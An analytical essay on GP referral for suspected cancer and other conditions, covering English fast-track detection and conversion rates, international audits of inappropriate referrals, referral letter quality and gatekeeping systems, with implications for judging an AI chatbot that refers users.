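A practice may refer many people because its threshold is low or because it has trouble telling who needs referral. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, separated these causes in individual GPs by measuring how well they recognised possible lung cancer and how inclined they were to refer. Burton and colleagues did the same for whole practices and found that more were outliers in threshold (36.8%) than in selection accuracy (22%).

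Across all these practices, Burton and colleagues estimate a detection rate of 47.4% and a specificity of 87.8%, on the assumption that 3% of people with suspicious symptoms have cancer. For every 1,000 people with cancer, that gives:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-tracked | 474 | 3,945 | 4,419 |
| Not fast-tracked | 526 | 28,388 | 28,914 |
| Total | 1,000 | 32,333 | 33,333 |

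The conversion rate is 474 out of 4,419, or 10.7%. Among the people whom GPs did not fast-track, 1.8% had cancer.

Only the figure of 28,388 depends on the 3% assumption. If 1% of people with suspicious symptoms had cancer, the specificity would be 96%, and if 5% did, it would be 79%. The detection and conversion rates would stay the same in both cases. Anyone comparing an AI's specificity with GPs' should therefore first check who counts as a possible patient.

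Burton and colleagues forecast that if every practice referred like the highest-referring fifth, urgent referrals would rise by 36.9%, for a 3.3% gain in cancers detected. These percentages have different bases. The 3.3% is 164 extra cancers out of all 5,000 in the model, including those found by other routes. The fast track already caught 2,366 cancers, so it would catch 6.9% more for a 36.9% increase in referrals, from 22,461 to 30,755. That is 51 extra referrals for each extra cancer, or a conversion rate of 2% among the extra referrals.

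This forecast is probably too pessimistic for a practice that lowers its referral threshold without getting worse at judging whom to refer, because it partly reflects the poorer selection of the highest-referring fifth of practices. That fifth included 193 practices with unusually low selection accuracy and 61 with unusually high accuracy, compared with 58 and 140 in the lowest-referring fifth.

The gain in detection may seem too small to explain the longer survival at high-referring practices. In Burton and colleagues' model, 78 more cancers per 1,000 go through the fast track in the highest-referring fifth than in the lowest. The difference in deaths between similar fifths was about 13 per 1,000. To explain that whole difference, the change of route would have to save one in six of those 78 patients, which is a large effect to expect from a quicker appointment.

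Timing may explain some of the gap. The detection rate measures whether a cancer came through the fast track, regardless of whether the GP referred the patient at the first visit or the fourth. Many patients who would have ended up on the fast track anyway may get there sooner if their GP has a lower threshold for referral. Those patients could benefit without changing the detection rate. Confounding may well explain the rest of the gap.

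The highest fifth makes 3,175 more urgent referrals per 1,000 cancers than the lowest. Even if referral explained the whole survival gap, avoiding one death during follow-up would take about 240 extra referrals. If confounding explained half the gap, it would take about 480. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a needless referral burdens the person referred, and on whether the extra patients delay anyone else's care.

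### Patients whom GPs did not refer

One option is to find the people GPs should have referred but didn't, rather than refer more people at random. Wiering, Lyratzopoulos and colleagues (2021) did this in *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines*, using the records of 48,715 patients who saw a GP in 2014 or 2015 with one of six alarm features for which the guidelines recommend urgent referral: blood in the urine, a breast lump, difficulty swallowing, iron-deficiency anaemia, rectal bleeding, or bleeding after the menopause.

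GPs urgently referred only 40% of these patients within two weeks, ranging from 17% of those with difficulty swallowing to 68% of those with a breast lump. Within a year, 9.9% of the referred patients and 3.6% of the others were diagnosed with cancer. The GPs were choosing with some skill, since the patients they referred were almost three times as likely to have cancer. But the patients they did not refer still had an average risk above the guidelines' 3% threshold, and they made up 1,047 of the 2,997 patients with cancer, or 35%.

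If GPs had urgently referred all 29,045 of the remaining patients, they would have made about 28 referrals for each cancer, far fewer than the 51 in Burton and colleagues' model, where practices refer more patients of every kind. GPs did not urgently refer 1,007 patients with iron-deficiency anaemia, and 96 of them (9.5%) had cancer within a year, so referring them all would have meant only about ten referrals for each cancer. Among patients with rectal bleeding who were not urgently referred, 2.8% had cancer within a year, slightly below the threshold.

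A GP who followed the guidelines more closely for anaemia would therefore achieve far more per referral than one who became more cautious in general. Similarly, before lowering an AI's referral threshold for every complaint, a developer should look for the complaints where the patients it doesn't refer have the highest rates of disease.

The 3.6% overstates how many cancers the GPs missed, partly because some of the cancers were unrelated to the symptom. GPs had not urgently referred 299 of the patients with rectal bleeding who were then diagnosed with cancer. Of these, 159 had colorectal cancer, 41 had prostate cancer and 21 had breast cancer. Some referrals are also missing from hospital records. When Wiering and colleagues added those that appeared only in GPs' own records, the share of patients referred rose to 48% and the cancer rate among the rest fell to 3.2%. A few patients had refused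 a referral. The researchers couldn't tell whether the delay had allowed any of these cancers to reach a later stage.

GPs were less likely to refer some groups of patients than others with the same alarm feature. The odds of referral for patients aged 18 to 24 were a fifth of those for patients aged 55 to 64, although the guidelines already take age into account. Patients with several other illnesses also had lower odds, especially if they had anaemia. GPs may have blamed the anaemia on an illness they already knew about, or hesitated to send a frail patient for an invasive test. The second reason could be sound, so a count of unreferred patients can't by itself show which decisions were wrong.

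### A decade of rising referrals

England in effect lowered its threshold for urgent cancer referral nationwide. Smith, Sansom and colleagues (2021), in *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, report that urgent referrals rose from 902,943 to 2,374,718 a year over that decade. The conversion rate (the share of urgent referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis) fell from 10.8% to 6.6%, while the detection rate (the share of cancers diagnosed through urgent referral) rose from 42.3% to 53.5%. These changes are consistent with a move along a single ROC curve.

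The trend has continued. In the year to March 2023, the conversion rate was 6.0% and the detection rate 55.6%, according to NHS England. GPs made 5,071 urgent referrals per 100,000 people that year, almost three times as many as in 2009/10. The magazine National Health Executive put the total number of urgent referrals at 3,035,698 for the 12 months to February 2024. A broader official count in NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, March 2026* (2026), which includes some breast-symptom and screening referrals, averaged 281,470 a month in the year to March 2026, or about 3.4 million in total.

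Round, Ashworth and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics*, calculate that the fast track found 66,172 more cancers in 2018/19 than in 2009/10. About half of that increase would have happened anyway, because hospitals recorded 34% more cancers overall. At the 2009/10 detection rate, the fast track would have found about 131,000 cancers in 2018/19 instead of 163,932.

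If urgent referrals had grown only in line with cancers, there would have been about 1.2 million that year instead of 2.2 million. The additional million or so referrals therefore led to the diagnosis of about 33,000 additional cancers, a conversion rate of roughly 3.2%. This is well below that year's average of 7.3%, but close to the risk at which the guidelines recommend referral. The policy was expected to lower the conversion rate, and the fall doesn't mean that GPs became worse at recognising cancer.

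It is less clear that patients benefited. The UK government's *Technical annex to the 2026 National Cancer Plan* (2026) reports that the share of cancers diagnosed at an early stage stayed flat between 2013 and the start of the pandemic in 2020, while referrals kept rising. The highest-referring fifth of practices used the fast track about twice as much as the lowest, and two or three percentage points fewer of their patients had late-stage cancer. National referrals rose by about two thirds between 2013/14 and 2018/19, so a similar effect might have produced a gain of one or two points.

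A gain that small could be hidden by changes in how hospitals record stage or in which cancers people get. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that increasing referrals everywhere would reproduce the differences between high-referring and low-referring practices. The share of cancers diagnosed early has since risen, and in the year to September 2025 it was 3.5 percentage points above its pre-pandemic level. But England also introduced lung cancer screening in that period. Progress was fastest in the poorest areas, and the government credits screening for much of the progress there.

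### Chance in one practice's figures

These comparisons all pool thousands of practices, and the same rates can be close to meaningless for a single practice. The typical practice in Burton and colleagues' data sees about 40 new cancers a year. If its true detection rate were 47.4%, its recorded rate would still vary by chance, falling between about 32% and 63% in 19 years out of 20.

If every practice were that size and had the same true rate, the middle 80% would still range from about 37% to 58% in any one year. The actual spread among the practices Mendonca and colleagues studied was 30.8% to 63.0%. So practices do differ, but a large part of the variation in a league table would be due to chance.

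Much of the luck in a practice's detection rate comes from which cancers its patients have. Smith and colleagues report that the fast track detected 65% of urological cancers in 2019/20 but only 3.3% of tumours of the brain and central nervous system. A practice with three brain tumour patients would look careless next to one with three bladder cancer patients, even if the doctors in both had done everything right.

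Murchie, Chowdhury and Smith (2015), in *General practice performance in referral for suspected cancer*, modelled how often such figures would identify the practices that really were performing poorly. After 25 cancers, the figures would identify 20% of those practices. After 100 cancers, which would take the typical practice two and a half years, they would identify 44%. Murchie and colleagues concluded that the methods then used to compare practices were misleading and should no longer be used.

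They also found that detection and conversion rates were less correlated when they combined several years of data. Both rates have the same numerator, the number of cancers found through the fast track, so a chance run of obvious cancers in one year raises both and can make a practice look thorough and selective.

Chance affects Møller and colleagues' comparison less, because luck largely averages out over tens of thousands of patients. It still puts some practices in the wrong group, which should make the true difference look smaller. That makes it more puzzling that the gap shrank when the larger analysis used five years of referrals. The shrinkage suggests that something specific to 2009, or to how the researchers analysed that year, enlarged the first result.

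### Judging an AI by one rate

A widely used chatbot could see more than 100 cancer cases in a day, so small numbers would not be a problem, but its conversion rate would still depend on who consults it. In the year to March 2023, 20.3% of urgent referrals for suspected blood cancers led to a diagnosis, according to NHS England, compared with 0.7% of those for suspected tumours of the brain and central nervous system. If a news story about brain tumours prompted thousands of extra questions about headaches, the chatbot's conversion rate would drop without any change in its judgement.

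Neither rate alone would show how well an AI refers people, even if its users stayed the same. Of the 33,333 people in the table above, 1,000 have cancer. An AI that referred 4,419 people would match the average practice's referral rate whether it caught 474 of the cancers or 300. An AI that referred only the 1,000 people with the most obvious signs, and caught 200 cancers, would have a conversion rate of 20%, almost twice the average practice's, but would miss 800 people with cancer.

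A developer who set a target for the referral rate or the conversion rate would also encourage the wrong changes. The easiest way to raise the referral rate is to lower the threshold for everyone, which in Burton and colleagues' model takes 51 referrals per cancer. The conversion rate is easiest to raise by no longer referring people whose cancers are hard to recognise, and Møller and colleagues found that patients at practices with high conversion rates lived no longer than other patients.

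The detection and conversion rates are much more informative when both are measured for the same kind of patient. The conversion rate is easier to obtain, because whoever receives the referrals knows what happened to the people who arrived. Working out the detection rate requires finding the cancers among people the AI did not refer. Wiering and colleagues did this for GPs by linking their records to the national cancer registry, but no one can do this for a chatbot whose users stay anonymous.

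Researchers could study the effect of referring more only because English practices differ in when they refer. If one AI model applies the same referral threshold to every user, there are no high- and low-referring groups to compare. Its developer would have to create them by randomly assigning users to slightly different thresholds and tracking the outcomes in both groups. Random assignment would also deal with confounding, which none of the English studies could rule out.

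## Audits: how many referrals are inappropriate, and by whose judgement

Cancer registers can show how many of the patients a practice referred had cancer, but not what the GP wrote in the letter or whether the patient went to the right clinic. In an audit, reviewers read a batch of past referrals, compare each one with a set of criteria, and mark it as appropriate or inappropriate. The reviewers are usually specialists in the service that received the patients, and they often know what the specialist who saw each patient found.

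*Ear, Nose and Throat (ENT) disease diagnostic error in low-resource health care* (Lukama, Aldous and colleagues, 2023) assessed referrals using four months of records from the ENT clinic at Zambia's highest-level hospital. It counted a referral as inappropriate if the referring clinicians had not tried everything available to them, if the patient belonged in another specialty, or if the referrer had skipped tests that their own facility could run. *Referral Patterns of Pediatric Patients to Otolaryngology by Primary Care Physicians* (Alothman and Alshahrani, 2025) assessed whether each child referred to an ENT department in Riyadh had needed a specialist's tests or treatment.

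Not every audit relies on specialists. In *Appropriateness of the Emergency Referrals Made by Primary Care Clinicians* (Anwar, Al Harthi and colleagues, 2024), five family physicians read the notes that doctors in Muscat, Oman, had sent with emergency patients. In *Using text analysis software to identify determinants of inappropriate clinical question reporting* (Venturelli, Ottone and colleagues, 2021), software compared GPs' requests for scans and endoscopies in the Italian province of Reggio Emilia with protocols that local doctors had agreed on.

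The oldest of the five designs is also the simplest. Fertig, Roland and colleagues (1993), in *Understanding variation in rates of referral among general practitioners*, asked hospital consultants in Cambridge, England, whether each new patient's referral was appropriate, without giving them any criteria.

| Place | Type of referral | Number audited | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reggio Emilia | GP requests for scans and endoscopies | 322,978 | 37% |
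| Zambia | ENT | 1,372 | 56.6% |
| Riyadh | Children's ENT | 336 | 31.5% |
| Muscat | Emergency | 591 | 59.9% |
| Cambridge | GP referrals to six specialties | 521 | 9.6% |

The results vary widely even within one specialty. ENT consultants in Cambridge objected to only one of 90 GP referrals, while in Zambia more than half were judged inappropriate. Zambian doctors typically get one or two weeks of ENT training as students, mostly watching, so they may well refer less accurately. But the Cambridge consultants were also answering a much looser question. When Fertig and colleagues had a GP check 308 of the Cambridge referrals against local guidelines, the share judged inappropriate across all specialties rose to 15.9%.

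### What counts as inappropriate

Lukama and colleagues found 777 inappropriate referrals. In 523 of them (67.3%), clinicians at a lower-level hospital could have treated the patient. In 186 (23.9%), the referrer should have tried a medical treatment first, and in 56 (7.2%), the patient did not need ENT treatment.

An AI could make any of these mistakes, though the most common one is not always the referrer's fault. Elwyn and Stott (1994), in *Avoidable referrals?*, reviewed 168 referrals from a one-doctor practice in Cardiff and judged 58 avoidable. They put 32 of those down to a lack of resources, such as a community psychiatric nurse. A GP without such a nurse had nowhere better to send the patient. Similarly, a chatbot that cannot prescribe has to refer someone who needs an antibiotic, however certain the diagnosis is.

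A chatbot that cannot check on a user two weeks later is likely to make the mistake of referring them before they have tried a treatment. In Riyadh, Alothman and Alshahrani judged 68 of 93 referrals for nasal symptoms inappropriate, compared with four of 56 for throat symptoms. They gave uncomplicated rhinitis (an inflamed, runny nose) as an example of what primary care can manage. According to Pulse, two English GPs read 1,995 referral letters from 20 practices and judged 15% inappropriate and another 8% too early. A further 7% were repeat referrals for patients whom the hospital had wrongly discharged.

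Other referrals are necessary but are marked with the wrong urgency. In Muscat, 107 of the 354 inappropriate emergency referrals could have waited up to a week, and another 45 were routine. Díez, Alpañés and colleagues (2026), in *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, found that primary care doctors had marked 207 of 447 in-person referrals to a Spanish hospital as priority, 121 of them wrongly. A specialist there reviews every priority referral to decide who should be seen sooner. An AI that marked most of its cases as urgent would likewise leave the receiver to decide which to handle first.

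The most common fault in Muscat was missing information. The notes for 291 of the 354 inappropriate referrals lacked an adequate history or examination, and 176 had no provisional diagnosis. Yet 202 of the 354 patients had real emergencies. At most 182 had the wrong urgency or went to the wrong emergency department, so at least 172 were judged inappropriate only because of what the doctor wrote. *Appropriateness of maternal referral system and its associated factors in Eastern Ethiopia* reports a more extreme case, in which only one referral in ten was appropriate although almost all were unavoidable.

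A better message would fix faults of this kind, and an AI is well placed to write one because it already has the user's account in writing and does not run out of time. But a better message would not help a patient who did not need to be referred. Completing the paperwork can also reveal other errors. Musa and Abdeen (2024), in *The nature of inappropriate referrals to wellness services in primary care setting*, audited 966 referrals to an exercise service in Qatar and found 34.9% inappropriate, mostly because the doctor had not filled in a form that calculates the patient's risk. After training and feedback, the share of referrals without the form fell from 28.4% to 20.6%. But moderate-risk patients sent without a required review rose from 2% to 10.2% of referrals, and the overall rate of inappropriate referrals stayed at about 35%. One possible reason for the rise is that, without the form,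 nobody could tell that a patient had taken the wrong route.

Criteria written for doctors may not suit an AI. Under the Omani protocol, a referral without the relevant examination findings is inappropriate. A chatbot that cannot examine anyone would fail this standard whenever an examination mattered, even when it was right to send the person to hospital.

### Judging with hindsight

Elwyn and Stott knew how each case had turned out when they judged it, and they acknowledge that this made them more likely to call referrals avoidable. In two cases, an infant with facial warts and a young child with a blocked tear duct, the parents had pressed for a referral and the problem cleared up before the hospital issued an appointment. The GP had to decide without knowing how long the problems would last, and it is easier to say afterwards that more reassurance should have been offered.

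The Riyadh criteria depend on hindsight. Under them, a referral is appropriate only if the child needs a specialist's tests or treatment, so referring a child who turns out to need only a nasal spray counts as inappropriate, even if the referring doctor had no instrument for looking far enough up the nose to rule out something worse.

In Alothman and Alshahrani's study, only 12.5% of referrals with tympanometry, a test of how the eardrum moves, were inappropriate, compared with 39.2% of those with no diagnostic test. They suggest that tympanometry may be a sign of a more careful doctor. But their criteria also list it among the specialist procedures that make a referral appropriate, so the criteria themselves may account for some of the difference.

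In Zambia, Lukama and colleagues assumed that the specialist's diagnosis was always right and counted any diagnosis that differed from it as a misdiagnosis. Of 46 patients whose ears were blocked with wax, 18 arrived with a diagnosis of "hearing loss, unspecified cause". The study counted these diagnoses as errors, although they were true and reasonable to give a specialist.

### Disagreement between reviewers

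Reviewers also disagree with one another. Cummins, Barry and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician consensus on "Inappropriate" presentations to the Emergency Department*, gave a GP and an emergency consultant the files of 306 patients who had attended five Irish emergency departments, some without a referral. The GP called 18% of the visits inappropriate and the consultant 35%. They agreed on 73% of the files, but two people marking files at random at those rates would agree on about 60%. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

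Two more consultants and a nurse manager then read the 136 files on which the first pair had not reached consensus. The five reviewers marked between 9% and 51% of these visits inappropriate, and the three consultants gave the highest figures. But when local pairs at each hospital reviewed all 306 files again, the GPs called 45% inappropriate and the consultants 28%, so the result depended heavily on which individuals read the files. Among the disputed files, 23% of the patients whose visits the first consultant had called inappropriate were admitted to hospital.

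Shared criteria help experts agree on which referrals are appropriate. In *Does clinical decision support system promote expert consensus for appropriate imaging referrals?*, four experts rated requests for CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis before and after consulting guideline software. Their agreement rose from 19.5% to 37.7% on a seven-point scale, and from 46.5% to 70.5% with the scores grouped into three classes. In Reggio Emilia, the software and a specialist agreed on 79% of a sample of colonoscopy requests and 86% of gastroscopy requests, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.66.

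But strict criteria can produce agreement by narrowing the question. In *Categorisation of lumbar spine MRI referrals in Denmark as compliant or non-compliant*, five raters each marked between 78% and 84% of 50 requests for lower back scans as inappropriate. The requests they marked inappropriate all failed because they did not state what treatment the patient had already had, or for how long. The raters could agree on whether these details were missing much more easily than on whether the patient needed a scan.

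A referrer can also learn to add the missing sentence. The share of inappropriate requests in Reggio Emilia fell from 44.2% in 2012 to 32.9% in 2017, while the health authority was sending GPs reports on their performance and tying incentives to it. The GPs may have chosen tests better or worded their requests better, and software that analyses only the request cannot fully distinguish the two. This would be a serious problem in auditing a language model, which could write a convincing request for an unnecessary scan.

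### The receiver's point of view

*Quality indicators for the referral process*, a Norwegian study of mental health care, proposes counting the referrals that the receiving specialist considers appropriate, but acknowledges that this reflects only the specialist's view. In *Examining the variation in GPs' referral practice*, Ringberg, Fleten and Førde (2014) instead asked Norwegian GPs about their own referrals, and the GPs rated the vast majority as medically necessary. They also gave the patient's preference as a reason for 43.7% of the referrals and not wanting to overlook anything as a reason for 27.5%.

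Neither side is neutral, because GPs have an interest in defending their own decisions and the four reviewers in Díez and colleagues' audit worked in the department that had to see the patients. The Cardiff audit suggests that each side also knows things the other doesn't. Elwyn, the referring doctor, and Stott, an outside GP, at first disagreed on 44 of the 168 referrals. After discussion, Elwyn gave way on 32, and Stott gave way on the other 12 after hearing more about the patients' circumstances.

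In Cambridge, the consultants objected to 8.9% of the referrals they received from other specialists, almost the same as the 9.6% for GPs. Some of these objections may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors more than a lack of knowledge among GPs.

### The patients nobody referred

An audit of referrals excludes patients the doctor did not refer, so it can detect over-referral but not under-referral. An AI that referred only the most obvious cases would do very well in such an audit.

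Fertig and colleagues gave 21 randomly chosen GPs a set of referral guidelines to use for two weeks, and asked them about every patient with a condition the guidelines covered, including those they did not refer. The GPs referred 22 of 194 such patients. They said that if they had followed the guidelines strictly, they would not have referred two of those 22 but would have referred six of the others, for a total of 26. The numbers are small, the difference was not statistically significant, and the GPs were judging their own decisions. Still, health authorities were then introducing guidelines to reduce referrals, and these results give no reason to expect that effect.

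Eliminating inappropriate referrals would also do little to reduce the variation between practices. The highest-referring practices in Cambridge referred 208 patients per 1,000 each year and the lowest 84, a 2.5-fold difference. Fertig and colleagues calculated that removing 15% of all referrals, all from the highest-referring quarter of practices, would only reduce the difference to 2.1-fold.

Audits are still needed despite their many weaknesses, because only reading the referrals shows what they contained and where they went. Outcome data could not have shown that 30 of the patients in Muscat went to an emergency department that did not offer the care they needed, or that a doctor had left out the examination. The most useful part of an audit is the breakdown by type of fault, and the least useful is the percentage marked inappropriate.

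A developer auditing an AI could avoid several of these problems by hiding the outcome from reviewers, having people from both the referring and the receiving side read each case, and publishing how often they agreed. The audit could also include conversations that did not end in a referral. This is easier for a chatbot's developer than for a hospital, because the developer may have logs of both kinds of conversation.

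### What a good referral message contains

Osman, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Defining a theoretical framework for a quality referral*, reviewed 54 studies of referrals from primary care. A good referral message includes the relevant history (including medicines and allergies), any examination findings, and earlier test results. It also includes a clear question for the specialist, the urgency of the case, and what the patient wants. The patient should understand why they are being referred.

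In *Quality of Referral Letters Written by Family Physicians to Otologists* (Faramarzi, Shishegar and colleagues, 2019), two ear specialists in Shiraz, Iran, assessed 1,000 letters while seeing the patients. They found that 74% of the letters did not contain enough information for a decision. Only 28.3% mentioned symptoms, and only 3.6% mentioned signs found on examination. The specialists considered the description correct in just 58 of the 283 letters that described symptoms, so a form with every box filled in could still mislead its reader.

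Patients, like specialists, can be poorly informed about a referral. Osman and colleagues cite a study of a British cardiology service in which 41% of patients did not know that their doctor had referred them. They also cite an Australian study in which letters about refugee women often omitted their need for an interpreter. Patients who advised on the review wanted to be able to add information themselves. A chatbot could offer this by showing the user the message and asking for corrections before sending it.

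Hospitals also have to send information back to the GP. In one of the Cardiff cases, a 71-year-old man had an X-ray of his kidneys and left hospital in July, expecting the clinic to review the result soon. By October he had heard nothing. His GP could get only a brief verbal report, which was not enough to advise him, and had to refer him again. Poor information, mostly from hospitals, accounted for ten of the 58 avoidable referrals.

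Osman and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies they reviewed, and they have tried their checklist on only 20 referrals. The evidence is therefore better on what specialists want in a referral letter than on whether patients do better when specialists get it. Osman and colleagues also warn that a letter has to balance detail against usability, so a full chat transcript would be a poor substitute for a summary.

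In a good message about the person with the headache, the referrer might write that the pain began gradually a week ago, that paracetamol has not helped, and that a sister has noticed a change in personality. The referrer would add that the person named 14 animals in a minute, and that nobody has yet examined the optic discs or tested for weakness. They would ask whether the person needs a brain scan within two weeks, note that the person has agreed to the referral and needs a lift to appointments, and say where to send the answer.

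## System comparisons: gatekeeping against direct access to specialists

Researchers can study how gatekeeping affects a whole population by comparing people who need a GP's permission to see a specialist with people who can go directly. Britain and the Netherlands require that permission, Germany and Greece mostly don't, and American insurers sell plans of both kinds. Audits can't show these population-wide effects because they assess only whether a GP should have sent a particular patient to a clinic.

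Sripa and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of gatekeeping, 17 of them from the United States. Twenty-one were observational and only one was a randomised trial. One of the 25 was a review of 26 studies, covering the literature up to January 2010. It linked gatekeeping to less use of care and lower spending, but the effect on patients' health was unclear. Sripa and colleagues searched up to September 2017 and reached much the same conclusion, which is unsurprising because only three of their original studies appeared after 2010. Most of the evidence therefore describes health plans of the 1990s and early 2000s.

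### Visits, hospital stays and spending

The trial took place in San Francisco and involved 2,293 adults who already used a public hospital's clinics. Compared with patients who had direct access, those who needed a gatekeeper's approval reduced their specialist visits by 0.57 more per year and had 0.14 fewer hospital stays. The difference in hospital stays is a 29% reduction, so the comparison group must have averaged about half a stay per person each year. These patients were unusually ill, which gives a doctor who coordinates care more opportunity to prevent hospital stays than with healthy adults. The estimate for specialist visits is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.05.

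*Effect of a gatekeeper plan on health services use and charges* (Martin, Diehr and colleagues, 1989) reports a trial that randomly assigned new members of a private health plan to either its standard version, which required a gatekeeper, or a version with the same benefits and no gatekeeper. The gatekeeper group made 0.3 fewer specialist visits per person each year, and its total charges were 6% lower. Hospital use differed little. The standard plan also gave gatekeepers financial incentives and penalties, so the trial can't separate the effect of their judgement from the effect of paying them to refer less.

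The findings of the observational studies vary more on spending. The earlier review reported savings of 6% to 80%, but one American comparison found total spending 29% higher in the gatekeeping plan. Members of that plan also made 28% more specialist visits. Both plans used the same network of doctors and required members to choose a primary care doctor, but the other plan let members see specialists directly. In *Providing patients with direct access to specialists does not necessarily increase medical expenditures*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the lead researcher suggests that charges to patients, doctors' incentives and reviews of treatment may control spending without gatekeeping. Sicker people may also have chosen the gatekeeping plan. When researchers adjusted for differences between the plans' members, the gap in spending on doctors narrowed considerably.

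Comparisons between countries also don't settle whether gatekeeping lowers health spending. Greenfield, Foley and Majeed (2016), in *Rethinking primary care's gatekeeper role*, found no significant difference in the share of national income that countries with and without gatekeeping spend on health. Where gatekeeping countries do spend less, gatekeeping may be a result of the lower spending rather than its cause. Ntais, Kontodimopoulos and Talias (2024), in *Gatekeeping or Provider Choice for Sustainable Health Systems*, cite the argument that gatekeeping developed in countries that already had fewer specialists and hospitals to pay for.

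### Adding or removing the gate

Studies of a rule change avoid some of these problems, because they can follow the same population before and after. When one group of American children switched to a gatekeeping plan, their visits to subspecialists fell from 1.6 to 0.5 a year. Among children with chronic conditions, visits fell by 57%, while they rose by 31% among similar children who kept direct access. But spending on the gatekeeping group's primary care doctors also fell, by 53%. A rule that only restricted access to specialists would not have reduced that spending, so something else about the plan must have changed.

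By contrast, when a large American group practice did the reverse and stopped requiring referrals, specialists' share of visits barely changed. According to Sripa and colleagues, it went from 29.0% in the period before the change to 29.6% in the year after for adults, and from 10.8% to 11.0% for children. Greenfield and colleagues mention one exception: children with chronic conditions saw specialists more often.

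The effect may have been small partly because patients kept their primary care doctors and still consulted them first. If so, much of what people attribute to gatekeeping comes from having a generalist to consult.

France and Germany have tried charging patients who bypass their GP. Since 2005, French patients have chosen a regular doctor, usually a GP, and paid more if they see a specialist without that doctor's referral, as Dumontet, Buchmueller and colleagues (2017) describe. Specialist visits had been rising before the reform, so a before-and-after comparison would understate any reduction it caused. Greenfield and colleagues call the scheme's short-term results disappointing. Specialists raised their fees, which offset the limits on access to them, and the incentives made access worse for poorer patients.

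Germany abolished a charge for outpatient consultations in 2012. The share of patients whose GP coordinated their specialist care fell from 49.6% in 2011 to 15.5% in 2016, and was lowest among younger people and those in less deprived areas. Visits to outpatient emergency services rose over the same period. The charge had evidently kept many people seeing their GP first, although a five-year trend can have other causes. The German patients behaved differently from those in the American group practice, so a developer can't assume that users will keep consulting a first contact once they are free to skip it.

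### Prevention and the accuracy of gatekeepers

Women in American gatekeeping plans were more likely to have had a mammogram (77% against 71%) and cervical screening (84% against 74%). Two of the studies in the review list exactly these percentages, so they may have used the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The difference in mammograms is more likely due to having a regular doctor who notices when a woman is overdue for one than to the restriction on seeing specialists.

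Some evidence also suggests that gatekeepers select patients well. In a study of 1,414 people with chest pain, members of the gatekeeping plan made 3.3 visits to cardiologists per 1,000 members, compared with 5.8 for members with open access. Yet among patients with known coronary heart disease, 33% of the gatekeeping group had cardiac catheterisation (a test in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart), compared with 19% of the open-access group. The gatekeeping group also had it sooner. The gatekeepers may have picked out the patients who most needed a cardiologist, or they may have referred only obvious cases. To tell which, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients the gatekeepers did not refer.

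Two other studies seem to show gatekeepers diagnosing poorly. Among 200 American patients with suspected hand conditions, the diagnosis was correct only 31% of the time when a primary care clinician alone had seen the patient. Among 209 emergency surgical admissions in the Grampian region of Scotland, the GP's provisional diagnosis was correct in 43.6% of cases.

Those percentages measure something a gatekeeper doesn't always need. Suppose a GP sees a patient with severe abdominal pain and thinks there is a 40% chance of appendicitis, a 30% chance of some other condition that needs a surgeon, and a 30% chance of nothing serious. If the GP writes "appendicitis" on the referral letter, there is a 60% chance that the diagnosis is wrong. But the GP is still right to refer, because the patient has a 70% chance of needing a surgeon, which is far above any sensible threshold for an emergency referral.

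Both studies also looked at patients who had reached a surgeon or a surgical service. GPs refer patients there partly because they can't work out what is wrong, so they will diagnose these patients less accurately than the ones they treat themselves. A wrong diagnosis does harm when it leads the GP to keep a patient who needs a specialist, or to choose the wrong specialist. Neither percentage measures how often that happened.

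An AI's score on diagnostic questions is a similarly poor guide to how well it refers patients. A chatbot could name the right disease in most cases but miss the few dangerous ones. It could also send nearly everyone to the right place while seldom naming the right disease.

### Cancer survival across countries

The review's most worrying result is that, in a comparison of 19 European countries, one-year cancer survival averaged 67.8% in those with gatekeeping and 73.4% in those without. These are relative survival rates, which allow for the deaths expected among similar people without cancer. The patients were diagnosed from 1995 to 1999, before England introduced its fast-track referrals.

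This is an ecological study, meaning it compares whole populations instead of individual patients, so it can't show whether the people who died had waited for a referral. It also can't separate the effect of gatekeeping from other differences between countries, such as the number of scanners or how early people seek help. Four of the 19 "countries" were England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so any other problem with UK cancer care in the 1990s would count against gatekeeping four times. Møller, Linklater and Robinson (2009), whose *A visual summary of the EUROCARE-4 results* supplied the survival figures, advised comparing the UK with countries of similar prosperity, data quality and healthcare.

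Several GPs objected in letters to the journal. Polak, in *Are the serious problems in cancer survival partly rooted in gatekeeper principles*, argued that reducing needless investigations inevitably means some late diagnoses, and that nobody should call either system better without comparing the harm those investigations do in each. Treasure, a GP in Edinburgh, raised the problem of lead time. If seeing a GP first delays diagnosis by two weeks, a patient who would have died 53 weeks after diagnosis instead dies 51 weeks after it, and counts as a death within the year.

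Two weeks of lead time would explain only part of the gap of 5.6 percentage points. If about 30% of patients die in the first year and the deaths are evenly spread, roughly 1.2% die in any two-week period. For lead time to explain the whole gap, gatekeeping would have to delay diagnosis by about ten weeks, and a delay that long might well cause deaths.

A later study measured where patients actually go. Harris, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *How the probability of presentation to a primary care clinician correlates with*, survival, asked 78 primary care doctors in 14 countries where four patients with possible cancer would first seek help. Here are eight of the countries:

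| Country | Estimated chance of first seeing a GP or practice nurse | One-year cancer survival |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 95% | 69.9% |
| Scotland | 70% | 64.4% |
| Sweden | 61% | 80.5% |
| England | 56% | 66.9% |
| Switzerland | 48% | 78.4% |
| Bulgaria | 43% | 60.0% |
| France | 39% | 78.2% |
| Germany | 36% | 77.3% |

Across all 14 countries, the correlation between the two was weak (−0.16) and not statistically significant. Lung cancer was an exception, at −0.57. A GP might plausibly cause delay with lung cancer because a smoker's cough is easy to attribute to something else. But Harris and colleagues tested four cancers and four kinds of clinician, so a few such results could arise by chance. The estimates also come from small groups of doctors, not from patients' records. Still, the study casts doubt on the simple division into countries with and without gatekeeping. Patients in some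 gatekeeping countries bypass their GP, and many patients elsewhere choose to see one first.

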